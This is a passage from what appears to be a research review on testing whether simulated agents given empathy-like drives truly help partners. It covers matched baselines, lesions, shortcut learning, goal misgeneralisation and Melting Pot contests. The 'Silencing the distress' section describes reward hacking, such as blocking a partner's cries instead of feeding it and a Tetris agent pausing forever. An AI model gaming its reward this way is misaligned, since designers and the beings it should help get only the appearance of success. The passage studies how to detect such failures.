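No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have increased what an agent gives up by helping while holding everything else fixed. Mehta and Shah varied the drive weight but not the lottery. Sanyal comes closer, using a corridor where an agent can fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner at the other. He ran five coupling strengths, from 0 to 1, under low, medium and high metabolic load. The agent helped at every coupling strength from 0.25 upwards at low load, but never at medium or high load.

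Helping appears to have required too much energy under the heavier load, but the load also changes how much energy the helper uses in resting and moving and how much it gains from food, which makes the helper needier. No tested coupling led to a rescue within the time allowed, so the agent may have been unable to save its partner however much energy it could spend. Raising only the energy needed to pass the food, in a corridor short enough for a rescue, would separate these explanations.

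*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates each agent's level of altruism from its behaviour. The method assumes that agents act almost optimally, know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. It is useful when researchers can't change the environment, as with recorded behaviour. But if their model of the environment leaves out a way that help gets repaid, that help will look like altruism.

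### A helper with nothing to lose

A designer can also give the helper no payoff of its own. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers that receive no reward for completing a task and do not know what the other agent, the leader, is trying to achieve. The helper is instead rewarded for the leader's "choice", which in small worlds can be measured as the number of different states the leader could reach within n steps.

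In one grid world, the leader can get an apple only if the helper stands on a distant switch that holds a door open. The helper learned to stay on the switch when the horizon n was long enough and the discount factor high enough, but not with short horizons and low discount factors, because the leader's extra options were then too far in the future to affect the helper's reward.

In a second grid world, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader needed no help. Helpers with a high discount factor but a short horizon harmed the leader by blocking the entrance, which kept it from getting the apple. The drive was working as written, because a dead end offers few places to go and keeping the leader out preserved its choice.

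Counting states is impractical in larger worlds, so Franzmeyer and colleagues used the entropy of the leader's next action, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each action. A leader equally likely to make any of four moves has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that makes one particular move 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time has about 0.24 bits. Entropy is low for a trapped leader, but also for a leader with one excellent option.

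It worked well all the same. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple before the leader could collect it, and the helper did about as well as one rewarded for the leader's apples. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded a leader from its pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice signal was easier to learn from because it changed at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when it was caught. (The tag helpers also paid a small penalty for leaving the playing area, so they did have some payoff of their own.)

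These experiments show that a drive can produce help without repayment or knowledge of the other agent's goals. They depend on the assumption that more choice is good for the leader, which the dead end contradicts. In most of them, the leader had finished learning before the helper arrived, although training both together gave the same results in the grid worlds. In the foraging and tag games, the program computed how much choice the leader had directly from the leader's policy, so the helpers did not have to work it out by watching.

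The strength of the drive remains unknown. R and c in the helping inequality are both zero for these grid-world helpers, so any positive drive weight is enough. With a weight of zero, a helper would have no reward to learn from, so the natural baseline is an agent that moves at random.

### A tempting alternative

To find out how much such a helper would give up, the researcher can put a second apple, which only the helper can eat, far from the switch and allow too little time to both eat it and hold the door open. The researcher then raises the apple's value from one set of training runs to the next. If the helper leaves the switch only when the apple is worth more than 2, holding the door open is worth about 2 to it.

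Adding a tempting alternative also tests how much an agent will give up to help, but it keeps the act of helping the same. The walk to the switch is equally easy whether the other apple is worth 1 or 5. A wider desert makes helping slower and harder to learn, so an agent may stop because it has become bad at helping.

Without the time limit, the helper could take the apple and also help its partner, like the rats that opened both tubes. If the helper can't see its partner from the apple's position, a sympathetic agent may choose the apple partly to avoid watching, so the partner should be equally visible from both places.

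The researcher also has to check that all agents value the apple equally. With no partner in the world, agents with and without the drive should walk equally far for it. If the agent with the drive doesn't walk as far, it values its own food less, and some of its apparent generosity requires little sacrifice.

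## How can one check that the tested drive causes the helping?

A selfish baseline shows what an agent does without the drive. Comparing it with a sympathetic agent reveals the drive's effect only if the comparison is matched, meaning that both agents have the same world, senses, actions, learning algorithm and amount of training, and only the drive weight differs.

Matching the learning algorithm across versions is difficult because settings that suit a selfish agent may suit a guilty one badly. Mehta and Shah chose the settings using only selfish agents, which keeps a researcher from tuning the guilty agents until they give the desired result. Tuning each version separately, with the same number of attempts, would be fairer. Each version also needs several training runs, because even 1,000 test episodes with one trained pair measure only that pair's behavior.

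Adding a drive can also make an agent's choices less random. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, show this for agents that usually, but not always, take the better action. Multiplying all their rewards by 1.5 has the same effect as making their choices 1.5 times as sharp. An agent that weights its own payoff at 1 and its partner's at 0.5 has a total weight of 1.5, so it will make fewer random mistakes than a selfish agent with a total of 1. The researcher can correct for this by scaling the weights down to 0.67 and 0.33, which keeps their ratio.

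### Seeing need and sharing it

A programmer who gives an agent a sympathy drive often also lets it see its partner's hunger. The agent may then help more because of this extra information rather than because of the drive. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, separated the two changes by training four kinds of agent.

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's need counts as its own |
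|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Cognitive | yes | no |
| Affective | no | yes |
| Full | yes | yes |

They repeated the comparison with further experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. An agent's need grows as its energy moves away from a set point, and its reward at each tick is proportional to how much its need has fallen. In the affective and full conditions, a coupling adds half of the partner's need to the agent's own:

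total need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

The first of their three worlds is modelled on an experiment with capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh. One agent holds the food and either eats it or passes it at each tick, while its partner cannot act. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy falls to low with probability 0.1 per tick unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food.

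Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times. Agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short because an episode ends once either agent has had low energy for ten ticks. In the "affective" and "full" conditions, agents passed food and both stayed alive much longer.

Yoshida and Man argue that an uncoupled agent should always eat in this world. Eating guarantees high energy on the next tick, while passing leaves a hungry agent hungry and puts a fed one at risk of losing its energy. Nothing the partner does can make up for this. The early end of the episode doesn't change this, since a fed agent that keeps eating earns no further reward anyway. The selfish agents were therefore following their best policy when they didn't share, and more training would not have changed that.

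We can also work out how strong the drive, w, has to be for an agent to gain from helping. This calculation is our own, covers one step and ignores later ticks. Yoshida and Man define need as −ln 0.95 = 0.05 when energy is high and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. A fed agent that passes its food to a hungry partner has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, which raises its own need by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 on average. It gains w × 2.94 from its partner's relief, so passing gives it a net gain when w exceeds 0.1.

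At the tested weight of 0.5, a fed agent with a hungry partner gains 1.47 and loses 0.29 by passing food, so the choice is easy. A hungry agent with a hungry partner should still eat, because its own relief is worth 2.94 and its partner's only 1.47. It should also eat if both are fed. An agent that sees its partner's energy should therefore pass food only when it is fed and its partner is hungry.

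The trained agents behaved broadly like this. In the full condition, they passed food more often when the partner was hungry than affective agents did. The affective agents could not see their partner's energy and passed food very often whether or not the partner needed it. This is also sensible, because by the same calculation a fed agent that can't see its partner should pass whenever the chance that the partner is hungry exceeds one in nine, and a fed partner has a 19% chance of being hungry after two ticks without food. A researcher who only counted passes might mistake the affective agents' lack of information for greater concern for their partners.

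### The corridor and the open field

In the second world, the partner is stuck at the left end of a five-cell corridor and the food is at the right end. The other agent has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a number that starts to harm the agents if it gets too low or too high. It falls by 0.003 per tick, a meal adds 0.1, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

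In the third world, both agents move around an open field and can fetch, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and each agent also has a small chance of an accident that strands it in the same way. In one example, an affective agent fetched a food pellet for its stranded partner, which could then move again.

The uncoupled agents did not learn to help in either world, and seeing the partner's need made no difference. However, the argument that a selfish agent should always eat doesn't extend to the open field, where a rescued partner could later rescue its helper. That return is small. An accident has a probability of 0.0005 per tick and the discount factor is 0.99, so the accidents an agent can expect add up to only 0.0005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.05 after discounting. A selfish agent has little reason to keep a rescuer alive for that. (The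 two agents in the field also share one neural network, which is a separate complication.)

### A control that helped unexpectedly

In the experiments so far, the simulator gave each agent its partner's true energy. Yoshida and Man next made the agents infer it. A fixed network turns each agent's energy into an expression, a list of five numbers that the other agent can see. Each agent trains a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applies the decoder to its partner's expression. This can work because the network is the same for both agents. The drive responds to the decoder's estimate of the partner's energy.

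As a control, Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, with random weights. If the agents helped because they had learned to read each other's expressions, a random decoder should have stopped the helping. The table shows the mean number of steps the pair survived in the corridor over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. In this version, agents that could see their partner saw its expression directly.

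| Condition | Trained decoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Need only observed | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Need only coupled | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |

An agent that starts at 0 and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so a survival time of around 350 suggests that the partner got almost no food. With coupling and a random decoder, the partner survived 1,628 steps on average, which would have required about 39 meals. Helping therefore did not require the agent to read its partner's need accurately. Training the decoder clearly increased survival when the agents could also see their partner, but when they couldn't, the intervals for the trained and random decoders overlap.

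Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and call for more experiments. They suggest that continuous energy may be the reason, since the result did not appear in the first world, where energy is only high or low.

A random decoder can still carry information about the partner. Suppose it outputs −0.3 when the partner's true energy is −0.5, and −0.25 when it is −0.4. Need here is the square of energy, so one meal lowers the estimated need from 0.09 to about 0.06, and the agent earns a reward for giving it. With another random decoder, estimated need might rise after a meal, and the agent would learn to keep the food. The results are consistent with a mixture of such decoders. An interval of ±795 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, as large as the average, so some pairs must have lived far longer than others.

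If this explanation is right, the untrained decoder distorts the partner's signal but still transmits it. A researcher could check this by plotting each random decoder's estimate of need against the partner's true need and seeing whether the agents helped only where the two rose together. Testing whether the drive depends on this particular partner requires disconnecting the estimate from the partner's signal.

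### Prediction without concern

Albarracin and colleagues compared agents in the prisoner's dilemma that differ in whether they learn to predict their partner and whether they value its payoff. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 for a lone defector and its victim. In each round, an agent predicts its partner's move and scores its own options by

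(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

A λ of 0.6 corresponds to a drive weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Pairs of selfish agents (λ = 0) never cooperated over 100 rounds. Selfish agents that also learned to predict their partner did no better. Pairs with the same predictive ability but λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. This is good evidence that concern made the difference, although each agent in these pairs had a cooperative partner as well as its own drive.

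Pairing an agent that has the drive with a selfish one shows whether the helping depends on repayment. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it always cooperated and its partner always defected, so it earned about 5 points less per round than its partner. It kept cooperating because, under its scoring rule, cooperating with a defector scores 5λ = 3 and defecting scores 1. The partner never repaid the help, so the drive must have caused it.

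A comparison can also miss a drive that is present. Albarracin and colleagues made some agents spiteful by giving them a negative weight on their partner's payoff. Pairs of spiteful agents defected in every round, but selfish pairs already defected in 99.9% of rounds, so the spite made almost no visible difference. To detect it, a researcher would need a game in which only a spiteful agent has a reason to harm its partner.

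Prediction had some effect near the point where cooperation becomes worthwhile. When the agent's own λ was 0.4 and its partner's was 0.7, learning to predict the partner raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%. Knowledge of a partner can therefore strengthen the effect of a drive, even if that knowledge has no effect by itself.

### Lesions and scrambled signals

A matched comparison shows that agents with the drive behave differently. Researchers can also lesion a finished agent, switching off or corrupting one part while leaving the rest alone, and check which behaviour disappears. This can show what the agent relies on when it acts.

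If an agent's policy is frozen, switching off the drive in the reward function does not change its behavior. This "lesion" therefore gives the same result whether the agent learned everything or nothing from its drive. To change the agent's behavior, the researcher has to alter its senses or its network. If the agent instead plans by calculating the reward of each option when it acts, the researcher can remove the drive from that calculation.

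| Change | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Train again with the drive weight at zero | Whether the agent needs the drive to learn to help |
| Blank out the partner's need after training | Whether the finished agent uses this information |
| Replace it with readings from another episode | Whether the information has to be about this partner |
| Train with the drive responding to another episode's partner | Whether helping has to relieve this partner for the agent to learn it |
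| Apply the same procedure without removing anything relevant | Whether the procedure itself disrupts behaviour |

Blanking out a signal may stop an agent from helping merely because it has never experienced a blank. Scrambling the signal avoids this because each value is still one the agent might normally see. Suppose an agent passes food in 80% of ticks when its partner is hungry and 10% when its partner is fed, and the partner is hungry half the time. The agent then passes food in 45% of all ticks. If the researcher replaces its hunger readings with those from an unrelated episode, it still passes food in 45% of ticks, but equally often to hungry and fed partners. Because the total amount of help is the same, the researcher has to compare how often the agent helps hungry partners with how often it helps fed ones.

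The lesion should also leave other behaviour intact. An agent that stops sharing may have lost the ability to carry food, so the researcher can check whether it still feeds itself. A similar check showed that the drugged rats still opened a tube for chocolate.

Two studies from overlapping teams disrupted parts of trained networks. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of artificial agents that had to coordinate their actions within a short time window for both to earn a reward. Some units in the agents' networks came to represent a decision to hold back and others a decision to proceed. The agents cooperated less well after the researchers disrupted these units. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) found that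 artificial agents took substantially fewer social actions when the researchers disrupted the parts of the network whose activity the two agents shared.

These lesions show which units the trained agents needed to interact, but not which reward led them to learn to do so. Jiang and colleagues' agents earned a payoff for coordinating, and a sympathy drive might well have produced similar units for holding back and proceeding.

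The same study also tested motive by changing the reward for mice. Two mice had to poke their noses into ports at almost the same time to get water. When each mouse instead got water for its own poke, whatever the other did, coordination fell to chance. Coordination also fell when an opaque divider replaced the clear one between them. The mice therefore used information about their partner, and they coordinated when coordination was rewarded.

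### Sanyal's hand-built helper

Sanyal, an independent researcher, rebuilt the comparison between seeing a partner's need and sharing it in a program small enough to inspect completely. His agent does not learn. It predicts how each possible plan would change its internal state, scores the results and chooses the best plan. The partner is passive, and nothing in the tests is random. He ran each condition with 64 random seeds and got the same result for every seed, which confirms that the program has no hidden randomness but adds no further evidence about the drive.

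In his one-step world, the agent switches from eating the food to passing it at a coupling of about 0.91. In his corridor, it also has to carry the food past a hazard. Without coupling, it ate the food and stayed idle while its partner's energy ran down. With coupling, it delivered the food on tick 9 and finished with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, while its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02.

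Sanyal then applied three lesions in both worlds.

- A sham lesion, which left the coupling working, did not affect helping.
- Switching the coupling off ended it.
- Giving the coupling an incorrect reading of the partner's energy also ended it.

The planner and the available actions stayed the same, so these results indicate that the coupling causes the helping. They also make it unlikely that adding just any number to the agent's need would have produced the same behaviour. The scrambled reading is a limited test, though. If the false signal showed a well-fed partner, we would expect the agent not to help, simply because it detected no need. A stronger test would use many partners and check whether the agent brings food to those that falsely appear hungry.

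The condition in which the agent sees its partner's energy without coupling is weaker evidence than it seems. Sanyal acknowledges that a coupling of zero removes the only route by which information about the partner can affect the agent's choices, so what the agent saw could not have led it to help in any environment. Yoshida and Man's agents, by contrast, had a network that could have learned to use the information if doing so had benefited them.

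The corridor runs under medium and high metabolic load also show a limit of lesions, which can reveal a drive only if it already affects what the agent does. No tested coupling led to help in those runs, so switching the coupling off would have caused no observable change. The worse-off agent averaged roughly 4% and 2% of its target energy under medium and high load, compared with about 33% with coupling and 15% without in the main corridor test.

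### Is the answer already in the reward?

One could object that this is circular, because the designer adds the partner's need to what the agent is trying to reduce, and the agent then reduces it. On this view, observing helping in an experiment only confirms that the program works.

Sanyal replies that his planner has no separate reward for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state, and the planner scores only that state. Cutting that connection stops the helping without changing the planner.

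This describes the program accurately, but the arithmetic supports the objection. One of the four quantities in the planner's score is the agent's "body-budget error", which has a weight of −0.4. Sanyal implements it as the agent's own distress plus the coupling times its partner's distress. The score therefore contains the term

−0.4 × coupling × partner's distress

which is a penalty for the partner's distress. It gets there through a variable named after the agent's body, but the agent has the same reason to reduce it. (The other quantities respond to the coupling less directly.) In Yoshida and Man's formula, the partner's need is simply one of two terms in a sum. A lesion that removes such a term shows that the agent was responding to it, and does not make it any less a social reward.

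The objection is right that nobody should be surprised when a strong enough coupling makes an agent help. It is weaker against results that the designer could not have predicted from the reward function alone, such as the weight at which helping begins.

| World | Drive weight at which helping begins |
|---|---|
| Food sharing, fed agent and hungry partner (our calculation) | 0.1 |
| Sanyal's one-step world | 0.91 |
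| Sanyal's corridor, low load | between 0 and 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma of Albarracin and colleagues | about 0.72 |

The first two worlds differ because a fed agent hardly needs its meal in Yoshida and Man's world, while in Sanyal's the meal gives about 0.25 units of energy to whichever agent gets it. Even within Sanyal's one-step world, the coupling at which passing starts to score higher than eating isn't obvious. Passing scores 0.400 less than eating at a coupling of 0 and 0.077 more at 0.95. A straight line between these points would put the switch near 0.80, so the effect of the coupling is not proportional to its size, although the helping inequality assumes it is.

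A threshold is most informative when a researcher predicts it before running the simulations, because the results could then contradict the prediction. Albarracin and colleagues derived that cooperation should become worthwhile at a λ of 0.42 (the source of the 0.72 weight) and should rise most steeply at about 0.45. In simulations of agents that did not learn to predict their partner, mutual cooperation rose from 28.5% at 0.4 to 82.9% at 0.5.

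Whether agents help selectively is more informative than how much they help. The affective and full conditions use the same coupling, but only the agents that could see their partner learned to direct food to it when it was hungry. The reward function makes relief rewarding, but the agent must learn when its partner needs it. If an agent can see its partner's need but shares without regard to it, the drive or the training is probably faulty.

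Failures are also informative, because they show the conditions in which a drive works differently from what its designer might want. Examples are the random decoders, the heavy loads and the caring agents that selfish partners exploited. Anyone who hopes to build such a drive into a real system needs to know about these conditions more than about another simulated world where it succeeds.

None of these studies tested whether a learned concern transfers to a new situation. Yoshida and Man trained new agents for each of their three worlds, so their results show that the same coupling can teach agents to help in all three, but not that an agent trained in one would help in another. A researcher could train an agent to bring food to a hungry partner, freeze its policy, and put the partner behind a door that only the agent can open. The food is already on the partner's side, so carrying food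 no longer helps. If the agent opens the door without having practised this with a partner, and agents trained without the drive leave it shut, then the agent has learned something more general than a route between two ends of a corridor.

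## How do agents learn shortcuts that look social?

Suppose an agent has a drive to relieve distress, and in its training world hungry partners always stand on a blue square. The drive gives the agent a reward of 5 for relieving a partner, and the food it gives up is worth 3. It learns to carry food to the blue square and drop it there. A selfish baseline in the same world keeps its food, so the drive clearly caused the behaviour. But the agent may have learned nothing about hunger, or even about partners, because taking food to the blue square earns the same reward as taking it to whoever is hungry.

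A rule like this is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when location no longer indicated the shape. They also repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart, despite having poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

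More training of the same kind doesn't help, because another million episodes with hungry partners on the blue square would reward both rules equally. Once the agent has learned that the square predicts relief, it also has little reason to learn to recognise hunger. In a similar effect in animals, called "blocking", an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal predicts it too.

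### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in an unfamiliar world but pursue something that only happened to match their reward in training. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

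The misleading cue can be a color as well as a place. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

In a third game, agents got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Similarly, an agent that trained where food was scarce might keep piling up food beside a partner that has already eaten, and an observer might well call the agent generous.

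Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed policy without a goal. The agent has misgeneralised if the first explanation fits better and the agent's reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low". This matters for the blue square because, if partners stand on it in nine test episodes out of ten, an agent that only follows the square still averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, out of a possible 2. A researcher should therefore separately report the episodes in which the partner stands elsewhere.

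### Three tests for the blue square

To find out what the agent has learned, the researcher freezes its policy and changes one thing at a time.

| Test | Agent follows the square | Agent follows partners | Agent responds to hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry partner stands elsewhere | Drops food on the square | Drops food by the partner | Drops food by the partner |
| The partner eats first, then stands on the square | Drops food | Drops food | Keeps food |
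| The square is empty | Drops food | Keeps food | Keeps food |

No single test detects every shortcut. Moving the partner doesn't distinguish an agent that responds to hunger from one that feeds every partner it meets. Leaving the square empty doesn't expose an agent that drops food whenever any partner, hungry or not, is on the square. If an agent responds to hunger only when the partner is on the square, moving the partner is the only test that exposes it.

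The researcher can also set the cues against each other, with a fed partner on the square and a hungry one elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same method for image recognition, where a picture might show a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. (Standard networks mostly see an elephant.)

If the agent does nothing useful when the partner moves, it may be unable to deliver food anywhere else. The researcher can check this by rewarding the agent during training for deliveries to several places, with no partner present. If the agent learns to do this but still takes food to the square the partner left, it has misgeneralised.

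An agent that passes all three tests may still be following a cue. If hungry partners are always thin, it may have learned to feed thin partners, including those that are thin for another reason. An agent can normally detect another's hunger only through signs, so the difference between following a shortcut and responding to need is partly one of degree. The evidence that an agent is responding to need is stronger when it reacts correctly to several signs that the researcher has varied independently.

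### Breaking the link during training

A designer can make an agent less likely to learn the shortcut by sometimes placing hungry partners away from the blue square. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. Small changes helped less in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. Moving the partner only a step or two from the blue square may therefore do little to prevent the shortcut.

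*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why occasional exceptions may not be enough. In our own example, suppose the partner stands elsewhere in 2% of training episodes. An agent that responds to hunger gets a reward of 2 in every episode. An agent that follows the square also gets 2 in most episodes but loses 3 in the exceptions, so it averages 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 3 = 1.9. Training that stops slightly short of the best policy could easily produce the second agent.

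The paper proves that training for the highest average reward can produce this error when the situations that would reveal it are rare enough. It proposes minimising the worst-case expected regret instead, where regret is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. For the agent that follows the square, regret is 0 when the partner is on it and 5 when the partner is elsewhere, however rarely that happens. The paper also proves that approximately achieving this objective protects against goal misgeneralisation. But the method can only use situations the simulator can generate, so it won't help if the designer never thought of moving the partner.

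*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, in which a planning agent learns to reject targets it can't reach. This should prevent some pointless plans, but it probably wouldn't stop our agent from feeding an empty square, because the square is easy to reach.

### Silencing the distress

An agent can also satisfy its drive without relieving anyone. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its reward function by doing something its designer didn't want. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead paused the game so that it could never lose. Reward hacking differs from the CoinRun failure, in which the agent scored badly on its own reward function.

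In the simplest social version, the agent looks away or shuts out the noise. Suppose a hungry partner will cry for ten ticks, and each tick of distress lowers the agent's reward by 1. Feeding the partner ends the distress at once but lowers the reward by 3. Sliding a screen across blocks the sound and lowers the reward by 1. The best choice depends on what the drive measures.

| Response | Drive measures the crying the agent hears | Drive measures the partner's true hunger |
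|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −10 | −10 |
| Feed the partner | −3 | −3 |
| Slide the screen across | −1 | −11 |

Although Byrnes's circuit has only an estimate of the partner's hunger, the designer can close this loophole by basing the drive on the true value stored in the simulator. Even then, if the drive penalises only the hunger of living partners, the agent may do best by letting its partner die.

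To detect whether an agent is silencing its partner's distress signal without relieving the partner's hunger, a researcher can record the partner's true hunger alongside the distress the agent perceives. If the perceived distress falls while the hunger stays the same, the agent has found a way to silence the signal. Two further tests present the hunger and the cries separately. In the first, a hungry partner looks thin but stays silent. An agent that feeds it isn't acting only to stop the noise. In the second, a loudspeaker plays the cries with no partner nearby. An agent that rushes to switch off the loudspeaker but leaves silent partners hungry is probably working to end the noise.

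No simulation study appears to have tested whether agents learn to look away from distress. The closest evidence comes from Batson's experiments with students and from the experiments in which rats could retreat to a dark compartment.

### Conventions between familiar partners

Agents that learn together can develop a shortcut that the designer didn't create. For example, one forager may go to the blue square when hungry because its partner leaves food there, and the partner may leave food there because the hungry forager comes. This works for both of them, but a stranger who waits by the berry bush gets no food.

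DeepMind's Melting Pot is a set of tests for this problem. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced the original version, with more than 80 test scenarios, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes the tests as measuring social generalisation, which is how well agents handle unfamiliar social situations with both familiar and unfamiliar individuals.

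A scenario combines a substrate (the physical world, with its map and rules) with a background population of agents trained separately. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train in the substrate without limit but never with the background population, and they can't learn during the test.

In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, so we might put one stranger among several foragers that use the blue square. In visitor mode, they are in the minority, and a single forager might have to watch the others to learn that they share food at the bush. In a third kind of test, every agent in the world is a copy of one focal agent, so they will all go hungry if that agent always waits to be fed.

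Leibo and colleagues found that training agents on the group's total reward often made them less robust with strangers than training them on their own rewards. Agents that share one score may learn conventions that rely on each training partner to do its part, though Leibo and colleagues don't say that this caused the result.

The main Melting Pot score is the average reward of the focal agents, which is a poor measure of kindness because an agent that gives food to strangers lowers its own score. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring what happens to the background agents, and a researcher testing a social drive should treat this measurement as a main result.

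### What happened in the contest

The 2023 Melting Pot contest made this weakness obvious. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen scenarios across four substrates. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winner used no learning. Its rules were handwritten for each substrate and included functions for telling its own agents from the others.

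Teams whose own agents scored well often left the background agents badly off, especially teams that used handwritten rules. In one example, two focal agents killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. Like the allies in Baker's Oasis, they cooperated at a third agent's expense.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the entries to find out which abilities lay behind the scores. The contest organisers had marked each scenario for 16 features, such as whether it required reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven, leaving out duplicates and features that did not go with lower scores. They then gave each entry an estimated ability for each of the seven demands and a "base chance" of doing well when a demand is absent. Their model multiplies seven numbers to predict the score, using the ability where the demand is present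 and the base chance where it is not. For example, if an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a scenario makes two demands, for which its abilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the predicted score is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95⁵ = 0.37

The higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance of success, so they did especially well in scenarios that didn't require social skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These results support the suspicion that several teams succeeded mainly by exploiting scenarios where cooperation helped little.

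The ability estimates are not fully reliable because they come from the focal agents' scores. An entry can seem good at reciprocity because it found another way to score in scenarios that supposedly require it. Some demands also appeared in only a few scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues left some entries out of the comparison because the model predicted them too poorly.

A follow-up contest applies the same idea to agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) emphasizes whether agents keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

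### Fish that prefer familiar company

An agent can also come to prefer certain companions without a social drive or a payoff for company. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) gave simulated fish a camera for an eye, a general-purpose neural network and a reward only for curiosity. Part of each fish's network predicted what the fish would experience, and the reward grew with the prediction error. There was no food or danger, and the reward function had no term for other fish.

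The researchers raised four orange simulated fish together in one virtual cup and four blue ones together in another. They then froze the networks and tested each fish alone between a shoal of its own colour and one of the other colour, over 1,000 trials. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) is an earlier version of the study. In that version, the fish spent on average 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour. Five of the eight spent over 90% of their time there, and the other three spent between 55% and 63%. In the later version, the preference appeared with all four curiosity algorithms tested. Real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62% of their time with the familiar type.

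Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, so experience with companions mattered. When the researchers cut the strength of the curiosity reward from 1 to 0.001, the evidence for a preference also weakened. That control is hard to interpret because it left the fish with almost no reward to learn anything from.

McGraw and colleagues explain how curiosity can lead fish to prefer the familiar. Other fish were the least predictable things in the cup, so each fish learned to keep them in view. They add that learning has to stop at some point, because a fish that kept learning would keep seeking surprises and probably wouldn't settle on its own group.

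On this account, the preference looks much like goal misgeneralisation. The fish learned to approach a colour that was associated with surprise during training, and they kept approaching it even when an unfamiliar and perhaps more surprising shoal was available. A researcher could test this by calculating how much curiosity reward each shoal would have given the fish.

McGraw and colleagues speculate that evolution may not have needed special social mechanisms, since general learning is enough. Their results show that it can be enough in simulation, but not that real fish learn this way, and the researchers say that other algorithms might produce the same behaviour. Staying near familiar fish is also different from helping them.

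The study still matters for tests of a social drive because designers often add a curiosity bonus to help agents explore. An agent that stays close to its partner out of curiosity will notice more chances to help and may seem attached to that partner. The selfish baseline should therefore have the same bonus.

### Looking inside the agent

Behavioural tests can only rule out the cues a researcher thinks of, so it would be useful to look inside the network and see what the agent responds to. Langosco and colleagues tried this with CoinRun. Their agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This was good evidence that the critic had not learned to value the coin.

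However, the critic's values predicted the agent's behaviour poorly. The critic gave the highest value to standing next to the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor moved the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent reached it. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, when its behaviour fitted a rule of moving right.

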